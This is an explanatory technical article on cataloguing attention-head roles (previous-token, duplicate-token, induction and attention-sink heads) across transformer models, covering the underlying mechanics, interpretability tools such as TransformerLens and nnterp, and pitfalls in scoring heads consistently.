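# Cross-model catalogues of attention-head functions in transformers

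## What an attention head does and what a catalogue records

Transformer language models, the neural networks behind systems such as GPT and Claude, produce text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Their attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares twelve models, which range from 48 heads in the smallest to 1,200 in GPT-2 XL. Heads develop their functions during training, and researchers find some of the same behaviours across many models. For instance, some heads attend almost entirely to the previous token, and others to an earlier copy of the current token.

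A cross-model catalogue records how every head in many models scores on the same tests, along with the role those scores suggest. These catalogues can be large. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting the insides of language models.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

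A model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that token's position. The model then applies a stack of layers, each of which usually has an attention part, with several heads working in parallel, and a feed-forward part that processes every position separately. Both parts read the residual stream and add their results back to it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the current position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become probabilities for the next token.

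Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets later layers read what earlier layers wrote. Only attention heads move information between positions, so without them the model would have to predict the next token from the current token alone.

### One head, step by step

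The vector x(i) is the residual stream at the current position i. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives a compact formula for what one head computes at that position, which breaks down into four steps.

1. The head multiplies x(i) by a matrix W_Q to get a query, q(i). It multiplies the vector at every position j up to and including i by a matrix W_K to get keys, k(j). The match between a query and a key is their dot product divided by the square root of their length d: s(i,j) = q(i)·k(j) / √d.
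2. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each by their total, so that A(i,j) = exp s(i,j) / Σ exp s(i,m), with the sum running over all positions m up to i. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The full table of weights A is the attention pattern, and every row sums to 1.
3. A third matrix, W_V, turns each x(j) into a value vector. The head averages these vectors using the weights in row i.
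4. A fourth matrix, W_O, maps the average back to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds the result at position i.

An attention head adds Σ A(i,j) x(j) W_V W_O to the residual stream at position i. Its four matrices are narrow, often limiting the head to 64 or 128 dimensions, so it can pass on only a small part of the information in the stream.

W_Q and W_K form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. W_V and W_O form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from the attended position and how that changes the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues illustrated this separation by imagining running a model once to save all its attention patterns, then running it again with those patterns frozen. If the model has only attention layers and normalisation is ignored, the heads' outputs in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

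A head in Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, shows why the distinction is useful. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that on a rhyming poem this head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Its QK circuit matches the "ee" sound at the end of the two lines, and its OV circuit copies the line break, which raises the probability that the new line ends there too. Testing only the attention pattern would reveal the rhyme-matching but miss the copying.

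### Four recurring roles

A previous-token head attends from position i to position i − 1. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified several in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, including head 11 of layer 4 (L4H11). This definition is purely positional, but the mechanism behind the pattern can involve content. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) decomposed L4H11 and traced its attention from "went" back to "John" partly to weight components that respond to names. Ablating the main components behind that step suppressed the previous-token pattern.

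A duplicate-token head attends to an earlier copy of the current token. Wang and colleagues found this role while studying how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has already occurred. Later heads use that signal to exclude "John", leaving "Mary" as the completion.

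An induction head also depends on an earlier copy of the current token, but it attends to the token that followed that copy and raises the probability of that token coming next. At the second "John" in the example, an induction head attends to "went".

Attention to the first token, the usual attention sink, is far more common than any of these. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that about 80% of heads in Llama 3.1 405B form strong sinks, meaning that they give the first position at least 0.3 of their attention on average. Usually that position holds only a marker for the beginning of the text. In their survey *Attention Sink in Transformers*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe one widely discussed explanation, which is that softmax makes each row of attention weights sum to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has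 to put its attention somewhere.

Barbero and colleagues studied a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the preceding token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the first token otherwise. The value vector at the first token is very small, so when the head attends there it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. They argue that models benefit from this resting state because repeated averaging would otherwise blur the positions together. When they changed a single word of a prompt, the change spread much further through Gemma 7B with the opening marker removed. This supports their account, although the model normally receives input with the marker, which may explain part of the difference. A first-token label in a catalogue may therefore mean little more than that the head was idle on the test text. The label will also be rarer in some newer designs, such as the gated attention described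 by Su and colleagues, which adds an input-dependent gate and reduces attention sinks.

### How two heads produce induction

Induction needs two heads in different layers. Suppose the text contains A B, then other material, then A again, and the model must predict what comes next.

In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at position B attends to A and copies information about A into the residual stream at B. That vector now encodes both the current token, B, and the previous token, A. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A forms a query that matches keys encoding "preceded by A". The key at B matches, so the head attends to B. Its OV circuit then copies B, which raises B's logit. Elhage and colleagues used the term K-composition for cases where an earlier head's output changes a later head's keys.

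One layer is not enough because a head computes each score from just two vectors, the one at the current position and the one at the attended position. Before any head has acted, the vector at B contains no trace of A. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this reasoning by letting each head blend a token's key with the key of the token before it, which supplies the missing information. With this change, one-layer models showed the sharp improvement in using earlier context to predict later tokens that deeper models show and ordinary one-layer models do not.

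The rule works for any A and B. When Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, its induction heads still attended to the right positions, even though the statistics of ordinary language could not have helped. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) emphasises that standard training produces induction heads from regular attention heads.

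Because the internal mechanisms of large models are harder to analyse, Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads in these models by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and makes the model more likely to predict that token. Most catalogues also define induction heads by behaviour, so an induction label on a head in a large model usually does not establish which earlier head, if any, supplies the "preceded by A" information.

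### Where the practice came from

The framework and the roles date from the early 2020s. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues worked with toy models that had at most two layers and no feed-forward parts. In a March 2022 follow-up, Olsson and colleagues scored the heads of 34 models over the course of training and ran more than 50,000 head ablations. They published the results in a model-by-model table, a forerunner of today's catalogues. By 2024 the list of named heads had grown well beyond the basic four. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys types ranging from heads for rare words to heads that merge the fragments of a split word.

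Induction heads undisputedly exist in many models, but Olsson and colleagues also proposed that they might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use what it has read earlier in the prompt. That claim has not held up well for learning a task from a few examples. Yin and Steinhardt found that such learning depends mainly on function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples demonstrate. In models above a billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads did about as little damage as ablating random heads. The results differ partly because Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads did matter more than function-vector heads on that measure in all but the smallest models.

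### The parts of a catalogue entry

Catalogue formats differ, but usable entries record the same few facts about a head. The example below uses a head that *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) identified in Pythia 1B, an openly available model with 128 heads.

| Part | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact model and version | Pythia 1B |
| Layer and head number | The head's address, counting from zero | Layer 4, head 4 (L4H4) |
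| Test input | The text on which the test ran | Sequences of 256 tokens with the structure A B … A, where A and B are random |
| Score | A number from the test | Attention to B at least 50 times what evenly spread attention would give |
| Label | The role that the score suggests | Induction head |
| Evidence | Any support beyond the score | Xu ablated high-scoring heads as a group and compared the damage with that from random heads in the same layers |

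A catalogue should record the test input, which is easily omitted, because a head can score well on one input and poorly on another. Olsson and colleagues scored induction on repeated random tokens, whereas the induction score in *HeadVis* averages attention over cases of literal repetition in ordinary text. Repeating the scoring can also change a head's label. Wang and colleagues had labelled L0H10 of GPT-2 small a duplicate-token head. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) replaced it with L0H5, which had the highest score in a new ranking. The revised list includes only two of Wang and colleagues' four induction heads, but all three of their previous-token heads.

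A label can also describe a head's attention pattern correctly but mislead readers about how the model uses the head. The induction heads that Wang and colleagues studied attend exactly where the definition requires, but on the Mary and John sentences their output mainly signals that "John" is a duplicate. This is a good reason to keep raw examples next to the label. The data format of *headvis*, Anthropic's open-source release of the HeadVis tool, stores sample texts from every tenth of each head's activation range, so readers can see weak and moderate activations as well as the strongest ones.

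### Why head numbers do not carry over

An address such as L4H11 identifies a head only within one model. An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so the order of the heads does not matter. Li and Shen (2026) state formally in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* that a model computes exactly the same function if all four matrices of every head move together to a new slot in the same layer. A layer with 12 heads allows about 479 million such orderings, and each layer can have its own. Which slot ends up with which role therefore depends on chance details of the training run, and L4H11 in GPT-2 small need not have the same role as L4H11 in Pythia 160M, which also has 12 layers of 12 heads.

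Heads can be reordered slightly less freely in many recent models, where groups of heads share keys and values. *LEMON* (2026) notes that reordering must then stay within each group. Layers, unlike heads, run in sequence, so swapping two of them generally changes the result. Layer numbers still do not transfer between models of different depth, because layer 4 is a third of the way through a 12-layer model but near the start of an 80-layer one.

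Comparing weights directly does not easily solve the problem, because two heads with identical behaviour can have very different matrices. Multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix and W_K by its inverse transpose leaves every attention score unchanged, though position encodings restrict this in some models. Li and Shen instead match heads by their combined QK and OV circuits, after rotating one model's residual stream to align with the other's. Catalogues mostly compare behaviour by running each model on the same kind of test text and treating heads with similar scores as similar, regardless of how the heads are numbered. This also works for models of different widths.

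Even the number of heads with a given role is partly arbitrary. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that one head is equivalent to two heads that each have its QK circuit and whose OV circuits sum to its own. A model with two half-strength previous-token heads can therefore compute exactly what another model computes with one.

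## Reading the heads of different models through one interface

Before scoring heads in many models, researchers need to extract the same quantities from each one. Most open models run on Hugging Face's Transformers library, which has separate code for each architecture, and the same part often has different names. For example, GPT-2's stack of layers is at `transformer.h`, whereas Llama's is at `model.layers`, so a script for one model fails on the other.

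Adapting a script to another model sometimes takes more than changing the names in it. GPT-2 computes queries, keys and values with one combined matrix, while Llama uses three. Some parts of a model return a tensor (an array of numbers), while others return a tuple, which holds several items, usually with the tensor first. According to the November 2026 release of nnsight, a GPT-2 layer returns a tensor but its attention part returns a tuple.

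Toolmakers have either rewritten every model in a common form or kept the original code and added a common set of names on top. The table compares some of the resulting names.

| Part | GPT-2 | Llama | nnterp | TransformerLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack of layers | `transformer.h` | `model.layers` | `layers` | `blocks` |
| Attention part of a layer | `attn` | `self_attn` | `self_attn` | `attn` |
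| Output projection (W_O) | `c_proj` | `o_proj` | Original name | `o` |
| Attention pattern, layer 5 | No fixed name | No fixed name | `attention_probabilities[5]` | `blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern` |

### TransformerLens: from rewriting to wrapping

TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, originally loaded each model's weights into a single transformer implementation. This implementation had named hook points where a researcher's code could read or change the activations, so the same script could run on every supported model.

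Someone had to fit each new architecture into the shared implementation by hand. Any departure from Hugging Face's version could introduce a bug or a small numerical difference. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, called this the biggest problem with the earlier versions. Version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families, and users kept asking for more.

By default, the old loader also folded the scaling weights of each normalisation step into the next matrix and centred the matrices that write to the residual stream. These steps preserve the model's predictions, apart from rounding, but change the weights and the residual stream. Researchers who compare weights or vector lengths across models therefore need to know whether the loader applied them.

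Version 3.0 of TransformerLens, released in April 2026, switched to wrapping the original Hugging Face code. Its new loader, TransformerBridge, uses an adapter for each architecture to connect the original parts to the standard hook points. It leaves the weights unprocessed by default, and a test suite compares each adapter's outputs with those of the underlying model. At launch, TransformerBridge covered 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. The old loader still works in the 3.x versions, but Larson intends to remove it in the next major version. The usual distinction between TransformerLens, which rewrote the models, and tools that wrap them is therefore out of date for new work, though it still applies to many published results.

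### NNsight and nnterp

NNsight has used the wrapping approach from the start. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues introduced it in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), together with a service that runs experiments remotely on models too large for a researcher's own hardware. The user writes ordinary Python inside a tracing block, and NNsight runs that code in step with the model. When the model reaches layer 5, for example, the code can read the layer's real output or replace it with a new value that later layers use. NNsight works with any model in PyTorch, the standard machine-learning framework, but it keeps Hugging Face's inconsistent names.

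*nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) adds standard names on top of NNsight. When a user loads a model, nnterp looks up its architecture in a table of renaming rules and maps, for example, `transformer.h` to `layers`. The original names still work. nnterp also provides accessors, shortcuts that return the same kind of object for every model. For example, `layers_output[5]` always returns a tensor, even if the underlying layer returns a tuple.

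nnterp then runs several quick tests on the loaded model:

- Each layer's output must have the expected shape, with one vector per token per text.
- Attention patterns, if the user has enabled them, must have one table per head, and every row must sum to 1.
- Editing an internal value must change the model's output.
- Skipping a layer must work without disturbing the order of the computation.

The sum test would catch raw attention scores taken from before the softmax, and the editing test would catch a copy of the pattern that the model never uses. However, a table with its heads in the wrong order would pass both. Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks and acknowledges that subtle bugs may persist. nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* also warns that some models may transform the pattern again after the point where nnterp reads it. Users can check for this by printing the surrounding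 source code.

Reading attention patterns requires running the model with eager attention, which is slower than other methods but stores the full table of attention weights. Faster methods such as FlashAttention compute attention in small blocks and never store the full table. Storing it takes a lot of memory on long texts. For one 1,024-token text, GPT-2 small's 144 heads produce about 151 million attention weights, or roughly 600 megabytes at standard precision. nnterp finds the table through the name of a variable in Hugging Face's code, so a new release that renames the variable can break access.

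Dumas gives the number of architecture families nnterp covers as 16 in the paper's abstract and 21 in the main text. The appendix lists 26 model classes, the units into which Hugging Face divides its code, and attention patterns work for 22 of them. One family can have several classes (Gemma has four on the list), which may explain part of the discrepancy. The project page for version 1.3.0, the release current in late October 2026, gives no family count. For a catalogue, the class list is more useful than any total. For example, it omits GPT-NeoX, the architecture of the widely studied Pythia models, so anyone scoring Pythia with nnterp should first run nnterp's tests on the GPT-NeoX class.

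### How an update silently broke experiments

Wrapping avoids most differences from the original model, but it leaves researchers exposed to changes in Hugging Face's code. In mid-2025, for example, version 4.54 of Transformers changed the output of Llama and Qwen layers from tuples to plain tensors.

Many research scripts used `output[0]` to take the tensor out of the tuple. On a plain tensor, the same expression selects the first text in the batch. Python raises no error, because both operations are valid. If a script set a layer's output to zero for eight prompts and averaged the effect, after the update it would alter only the first prompt, and the average effect would look about one-eighth as large as it should. This problem would not have affected scripts that read only attention patterns.

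Hugging Face's release notes for *transformers 4.54.0* mention a cleanup of how models handle optional outputs but don't list the new return type among the breaking changes. According to Dumas, nnterp's load-time tests caught the problem on the day of the release. Later updates have continued to change the internals. Hugging Face's *Release v5.6.0*, from April 2026, broke any code that called a position-encoding function inside the attention module, though that failure at least produced an error. nnterp now warns users if it hasn't been tested with their versions of Transformers and NNsight. Catalogue authors would do well to publish these version numbers alongside their scores.

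### Isolating one head's output

Many tests use what a head writes as well as where it attends. Models normally join the averaged value vectors of all heads in a layer end to end and multiply the result by W_O, the output projection, without computing each head's output separately. In GPT-2 small, each layer has 12 heads of width 64, so the joined vector has 768 numbers.

McCormick (2025) shows why it is still possible to separate the heads. If z₀ to z₁₁ are the 12 averages, and W₀ to W₁₁ are the matching blocks of 64 rows in W_O, then

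[z₀ z₁ … z₁₁] W_O = z₀W₀ + z₁W₁ + … + z₁₁W₁₁.

Each term is one head's contribution. To isolate L4H11, the previous-token head in GPT-2 small, a researcher does the following:

1. Capture the input to the output projection in layer 4.
2. Take entries 704 to 767, counting from zero. These are the 64 numbers from head 11.
3. Multiply them by rows 704 to 767 of W_O. The result is the 768-number vector that this head adds to the residual stream.

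Ablating the head is simpler. The researcher replaces those 64 numbers with zeros or averages and lets the model continue. This has to happen before the projection, because afterwards each of the 768 output numbers mixes contributions from all 12 heads.

After the projection, GPT-2 also adds a bias, a fixed vector that belongs to no particular head. The value vectors contain a second bias. Because each row of attention weights sums to 1, this second bias adds the same vector at every position regardless of the text. TransformerLens can therefore merge it into the first bias without changing the model's predictions.

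Scripts should read the head width from the model's settings, because dividing the residual stream's width by the number of heads does not always give the right value. Division works for GPT-2, but the default settings in Hugging Face's *gpt oss* documentation, for OpenAI's open-weight models, specify a residual stream of 2,880 numbers and 64 heads of width 64. Division would give a width of 45, and every slice except the first would start in the wrong place.

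TransformerLens has a switch that computes every head's contribution, but it uses a lot of memory. For GPT-2 small, each layer then stores 12 full-width vectors per token instead of one. In nnterp, the standard names cover each layer's attention only as a whole, so a user who wants to slice heads has to find the output projection under its original name. Access to queries, keys and values is still on the to-do list for version 1.3.0.

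Measuring a head's contribution takes extra care in some newer designs. OLMo 2 normalises the attention part's output before adding it to the residual stream, so the size of one head's contribution depends partly on the outputs of the other heads in the layer. Qwen3.5 multiplies each head's output by a gate before the projection, so a head can attend strongly to a token and still add very little to the residual stream. The gate also shares a matrix with the queries, making it twice the usual width. The adapter in TransformerLens' *qwen3_5 module* separates the two before any analysis of the query weights.

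### What a shared interface leaves different

A common set of names lets researchers run the same test on many models, but the test may not measure the same thing in each, partly because models use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. A word that is a single token in one model may be three in another. A previous-token head would then attend to the previous word in the first model, but often to an earlier fragment of the same word in the second. Small changes in the text also matter, since "hello", "Hello" and "hello" with a space before it are usually three distinct tokens. Using random tokens from each model's own vocabulary avoids splitting words, but the resulting sequences don't resemble ordinary text.

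Tools also differ in whether they add a start-of-text marker. According to its documentation, TransformerLens' bridge module adds one by default, even for models that never saw one in training, because heads tend to attend to the first position when no other token is relevant. An earlier release, version 2.11, turned the marker off by default for Qwen models. The choice can change how much attention the first position gets, and therefore which heads look like attention sinks. Adding the marker also shifts every later token by one position. If a script calculates the positions for an induction test before the marker is added, it will read the wrong cells of the attention pattern, and a real induction head could score near zero.

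Many recent models share keys and values between heads to save memory, and this needs care too. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads per layer but only eight sets of keys and values, so each set serves four heads. Each head still has its own queries, attention pattern and slice of the output projection, so a catalogue can score all 32. But editing one key changes the attention of four heads, and code written for 32 key matrices will get only eight. TransformerLens added an option in version 2.6 to give each head its own copy, according to its *Releases* page. DeepSeek's models take sharing further. McCormick describes a design in which all 128 heads in a layer build their keys and values from one 512-number vector.

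Sliding windows affect scores more directly. In some layers, heads can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. The limit is 128 in gpt-oss, which alternates these layers with ones that have no such limit. If an induction test repeats a block of 200 random tokens, the token that the head should attend to is 199 positions back, beyond the window, so every head in a windowed layer scores zero. Repeating a block of 50 tokens would keep that token within the window. The first token also drops out of reach after 128 positions, so these heads cannot use it as a sink later in the text.

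Some layers have no attention pattern. Hybrid models combine ordinary softmax attention with methods of carrying information forward that need less computation. One such method, linear attention, keeps a fixed-size running summary and updates it at each token, rather than computing a row of weights over all earlier tokens. Qwen3.5 has three linear-attention layers for every softmax layer. Hugging Face's documentation for LFM2, a family of small models from Liquid AI, describes a mixture of attention and convolution layers. The convolution layers combine each token with a few of its neighbours.

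There appears to be no standard rule for counting heads in hybrids. TransformerLens provides a list of head labels for the softmax layers alone and keeps their original layer numbers. If a model's first softmax layer is layer 3, its first head is L3H0. Leaving out the other layers makes sense for tests that score attention patterns, because those layers have none. Linear-attention layers also have units called heads, but their number is ambiguous. For example, the default settings in Modular's *qwen3 5* documentation give each of these layers 16 key heads and 48 value heads.

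The share of a model's heads that perform a given function can depend heavily on which heads are counted. The MiniMax model in Hugging Face's release notes for *transformers 4.53.0* has 80 layers with 64 heads each, and only every eighth layer uses softmax attention. It therefore has 640 heads with attention patterns, or 5,120 heads if the linear-attention layers are included. Twenty induction heads would be about 3% of the first total and 0.4% of the second.

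## Scoring where a head attends

A pattern score measures how well a head's attention pattern fits a role. The researcher first decides which cells of the table A(i,j) a head with that role should fill, then runs the model on a test text and averages the head's weights in those target cells:

score = (1/N) Σ A(i,j),

where the sum runs over the N target cells. The calculation takes very little time once the model has run, so it is practical to score every head in a model.

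### The cells behind each score

In this table, t(i) is the token at position i, counting from 1.

| Score | Target cells (i,j) |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | j = i − 1 |
| Duplicate-token | j < i and t(j) = t(i) |
| Induction, or prefix-matching | 1 < j < i and t(j − 1) = t(i) |
| First-token | j = 1 and i > 1 |
| Self | j = i and i > 1 |
| Local | j from i − 5 to i − 2 |

The first-token and self scores leave out row 1 because the first token can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is always 1.

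Definitions of "local" vary. The table uses Xu's, which averages the attention weights at four positions. Because all the weights in a row sum to 1, this average cannot exceed 0.25. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026), which scored the 192 heads of a small model, instead measures the total attention within a window of five tokens. This total can reach 1, and if the window includes the previous token, every previous-token head also counts as local.

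### A worked example

Suppose the test text is p q r p q r, a block of three random tokens repeated once. In the grid below, each row is the position a head attends from, and each column is a position it can attend to. P marks the previous-token cells, D marks the duplicate-token cells, and I marks the induction cells. The numbers in brackets are one head's attention weights.

| | 1: p | 2: q | 3: r | 4: p | 5: q | 6: r |
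|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: p | | | | | | |
| 2: q | P | | | | | |
| 3: r | | P | | | | |
| 4: p | D | I (0.6) | P | | | |
| 5: q | | D | I (0.7) | P | | |
| 6: r | | | D | I (0.8) | P | |

At position 4, the current token is p. Its earlier copy is at position 1, so (4,1) is a duplicate-token cell. The token after that copy is at position 2, so (4,2) is an induction cell. By the same reasoning, (5,3) and (6,4) are also induction cells. The head's induction score is the mean over these three cells, (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.7.

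On very short texts, the scores for different roles overlap. Cells (2,1) and (4,1) also count towards the first-token score, so a head that attended only to the first token would score 0.2 as a previous-token head and 0.33 as a duplicate-token head. On a text of a few hundred tokens, this overlap is negligible.

Different software can also give the same pattern different scores. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026) reproduces the code of the library's head detector. By default, the detector divides the attention in the target cells by all the attention in the table. The table above has six rows that each sum to 1, so the head would score 2.1 / 6 = 0.35. Even a perfect induction head could score only 0.5, because the first three rows contain no induction cells. The detector's other setting subtracts the average mismatch between the real table and an ideal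 one, which would give this head 0.2. A catalogue therefore needs to include its scoring formula.

Averaging over all induction cells lowers the maximum possible score when a block is repeated several times. Olsson and colleagues repeated 25 random tokens four times and described their score as this kind of average. A token in the fourth block has three earlier copies and therefore three induction cells, but the attention weights in its row still sum to 1. In total, 75 rows contain 150 induction cells, so a perfect head would average only 0.5. Adding up the target weights in each row, and then averaging over the rows, would raise the maximum to 1.

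Heads may also attend more to some earlier copies than to others. *Not induction heads created equal* (Saanum, 2025) reports that most of the induction heads attended mainly to copies from the matching context. An average over all copies hides this difference. If a token has two earlier copies, a head that attends only to the relevant one and a head that splits its attention evenly between them both score 0.5.

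### Why the tests use repeated random tokens

In ordinary text, a head can attend to the scored position without performing the function being measured. For example, it might attend from "New" to an earlier "York" only because "York" often follows "New". Olsson and colleagues used repeated blocks of random tokens to rule this out. Repetition is the only structure in such text, so neither grammar nor meaning can guide the head to the target. Neel Nanda also used repeated random tokens for the Induction Mosaic, an early public catalogue.

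Wang and colleagues drew their random tokens uniformly from GPT-2's whole vocabulary, whereas Olsson and colleagues excluded the most and least common tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, shuffled the tokens of real documents. Shuffling real text avoids tokens that the model hardly saw in training, which could cause odd behaviour unrelated to a head's role.

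Random blocks can also contain accidental repeats. If a block has 100 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, there is about a 9% chance that at least one token appears twice. TransformerLens handles this by comparing tokens to find the target cells, which is safer than assuming that every copy is one block back.

Olsson and colleagues also put a start-of-text marker before the repeated blocks, noting that some heads that match prefixes in real text get anomalously low scores without it. In their small attention-only models, the scores correlated well with a second measure of prefix matching, which combined the heads' weight matrices with how strongly each earlier head attended to the previous token in an example text. This is good evidence that the test detects the intended mechanism in simple models, but they did not report the same check for their larger ones.

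### When distance alone produces an induction score

In the grid above, all three induction cells are two positions back. When a block of length L repeats once, every induction cell is L − 1 positions back. A head that always attended L − 1 positions back would therefore get a perfect induction score without comparing any tokens. With the four blocks of 25 that Olsson and colleagues used, a head that always attended 24 positions back would score 0.5 under their formula, the same as a perfect induction head.

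Few heads are likely to attend exactly 24 or 99 positions back. The risk is greater with short blocks, because many heads favour nearby tokens, and some may prefer the token two or three positions back. Models can learn positional shortcuts when the training data allow it. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyses a one-layer transformer trained to respond to the second appearance of a trigger by copying the token that followed the first. In each training text, the stretch before the first trigger was as long as the stretch between the two triggers, so the right token was always at the midpoint. The model learned to match tokens when these lengths varied enough between texts. Otherwise it learned to attend to the midpoint, which failed on texts where the two stretches had different lengths. The model was much simpler than a real language model, but a test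 can have the same weakness if its lengths vary too little.

The simple fix is to vary L. If each test text has a random block length from 20 to 60, a head that always looks back 24 positions finds the target only when L is 25. Its average score falls to about 0.02, while a real induction head should be largely unaffected. In tests with the structure A B … A, a head could still attend to the midpoint if the first A is always halfway along, so the amount of text before the first A and the distance between the two copies should vary independently.

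In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) built a training task on this principle. One item in a random sequence is correlated with the final item, and the model must output the item that comes right after this match. The match is equally likely to be at any position except the last, so the model can't find it by always attending a fixed distance back. Transformers that solved the task developed previous-token and induction heads, whose scores rose from near chance to nearly 1 just as the error fell. The inputs are vectors of random numbers rather than words, so the task suits newly trained models better than existing language models.

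Researchers can also check whether a high-scoring head is merely positional by running the model on random tokens with no repetition and measuring the head's attention L − 1 positions back. The score would stay high for a positional head but drop for an induction head.

### Raw averages and selectivity ratios

A raw average of 0.7 means that the head puts 70% of its attention on the target. Low scores are harder to interpret, because even a head with no preference gives the target some attention. At position i, such a head gives each visible token a weight of 1/i, so its previous-token score would be about 0.29 on a 6-token text, 0.025 on 200 tokens and 0.006 on 1,024.

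Xu corrects for this with a selectivity ratio, measured at the last position of the text:

selectivity = attention to the target positions / (1 / (T − k)),

where T is the number of tokens and k is the number of target positions. A ratio of about 1 means that the head shows no preference for a single target. If there are several targets, the catalogue should specify whether it adds up or averages their weights, because evenly spread attention gives a ratio of about k in the first case and about 1 in the second.

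The ratio makes weak preferences visible, but it depends heavily on the length of the text. The table shows this for one target position.

| Tokens in text | Ratio for a head that gives the target 0.2 of its attention | Attention needed for a ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 13 | 0.79 |
| 256 | 51 | 0.20 |
| 1,024 | 205 | 0.05 |

A fixed cut-off of 50 would therefore require a head to put most of its attention on the target in a 64-token text, but only a twentieth of it in a 1,024-token text. Two catalogues with the same cut-off could disagree about a head because their test texts differ in length. Publishing the raw attention and T alongside the ratio lets readers convert between them.

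Xu's own numbers need a further correction. Xu reports a ratio of 27,776 for a previous-token head, but the formula above cannot give more than 255 on a 256-token text with one target. Xu probably used the head's actual average attention to the other positions as the baseline, which is how Xu describes the ratio in one experiment. With that baseline, a head that gives the target 0.2 of its attention spreads 0.8 over the 255 other positions, so its ratio is about 64 rather than 51.

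This version of the ratio exaggerates the differences between strong heads. Attention of 0.99 gives a ratio of about 25,000, and 0.999 gives about 255,000. The second head looks ten times as selective, although its attention to the target is less than 1% higher. The raw average is more informative for strong heads.

Xu assigns a head to a role if its highest ratio is at least 30, with stricter cut-offs of 50 for induction circuits and 100 for previous-token circuits. A later section covers the ablations that tested the induction cut-off. To see how high a ratio could get by chance, Xu also measured attention to 500 randomly chosen target positions in each model. A ratio of 2 was above the 99th percentile of these results in every model, so it could serve as a first filter, but it is far too low to justify a label.

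Scoring from one position is also less reliable than averaging over many. Xu classified heads in a model with 124 million parameters at the last position, then at four earlier ones. Seven of nine previous-token labels and 11 of 14 self labels were the same at all five positions, so about a fifth of these labels depended on the position used.

### How attention sinks lower other scores

Each row of an attention pattern sums to 1, so attention to a sink leaves less for everything else. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token and 0.2 to the induction target. Its induction score is only 0.2, even though it attends to no other tokens. Wang and colleagues found that L5H8 in GPT-2 small gave the induction target less than 0.1 of its attention on their Mary and John sentences, although only the first token received more.

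Sinks can also hide a role when a catalogue gives each head a single label. On a 256-token text, the head with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would have a first-token ratio of 204 and an induction ratio of 51, so choosing the highest ratio would label it a first-token head. In the three models of about a billion active parameters that Xu tested, 54% to 78% of heads got a first-token label this way. Xu therefore searched for induction heads by their induction ratio alone. In Pythia 410M, for example, this search found L11H14, which had a first-token ratio of 287 and an induction ratio of 124.

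A head with a high first-token score may still be active at some positions. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined heads that help models learn a modified form of addition from examples. Many of them attended to the start marker, but mostly at positions that did not matter for the task. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) uses a more precise measure for small models trained on an induction task. It averages attention to the first token only at positions where no informed prediction is possible, and counts a head as a sink head if the average is above 0.9. Informed prediction is also impossible in the first block of a repeated random text, since nothing has repeated yet. Scoring sinks on the first block and induction on the second would show whether a head attends to the first token when it has no match and performs induction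 when it finds one.

Another option is to remove the first token from the pattern and rescale the rest:

adjusted weight = A(i,j) / (1 − A(i,1)).

This rescaling raises the example head's score from 0.2 to 1, but it can also make a nearly inactive head look important. A head that gave 0.99 of its attention to the first token and 0.006 to the target would get an adjusted score of 0.6. Catalogues that rescale should therefore publish the unadjusted score as well.

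TransformerLens has a setting that ignores the first token. In the April 2026 code, if a user supplies several texts at once and gives the role by name, the code scores each text with the default settings and drops this option without warning. Scoring the texts one at a time avoids the problem.

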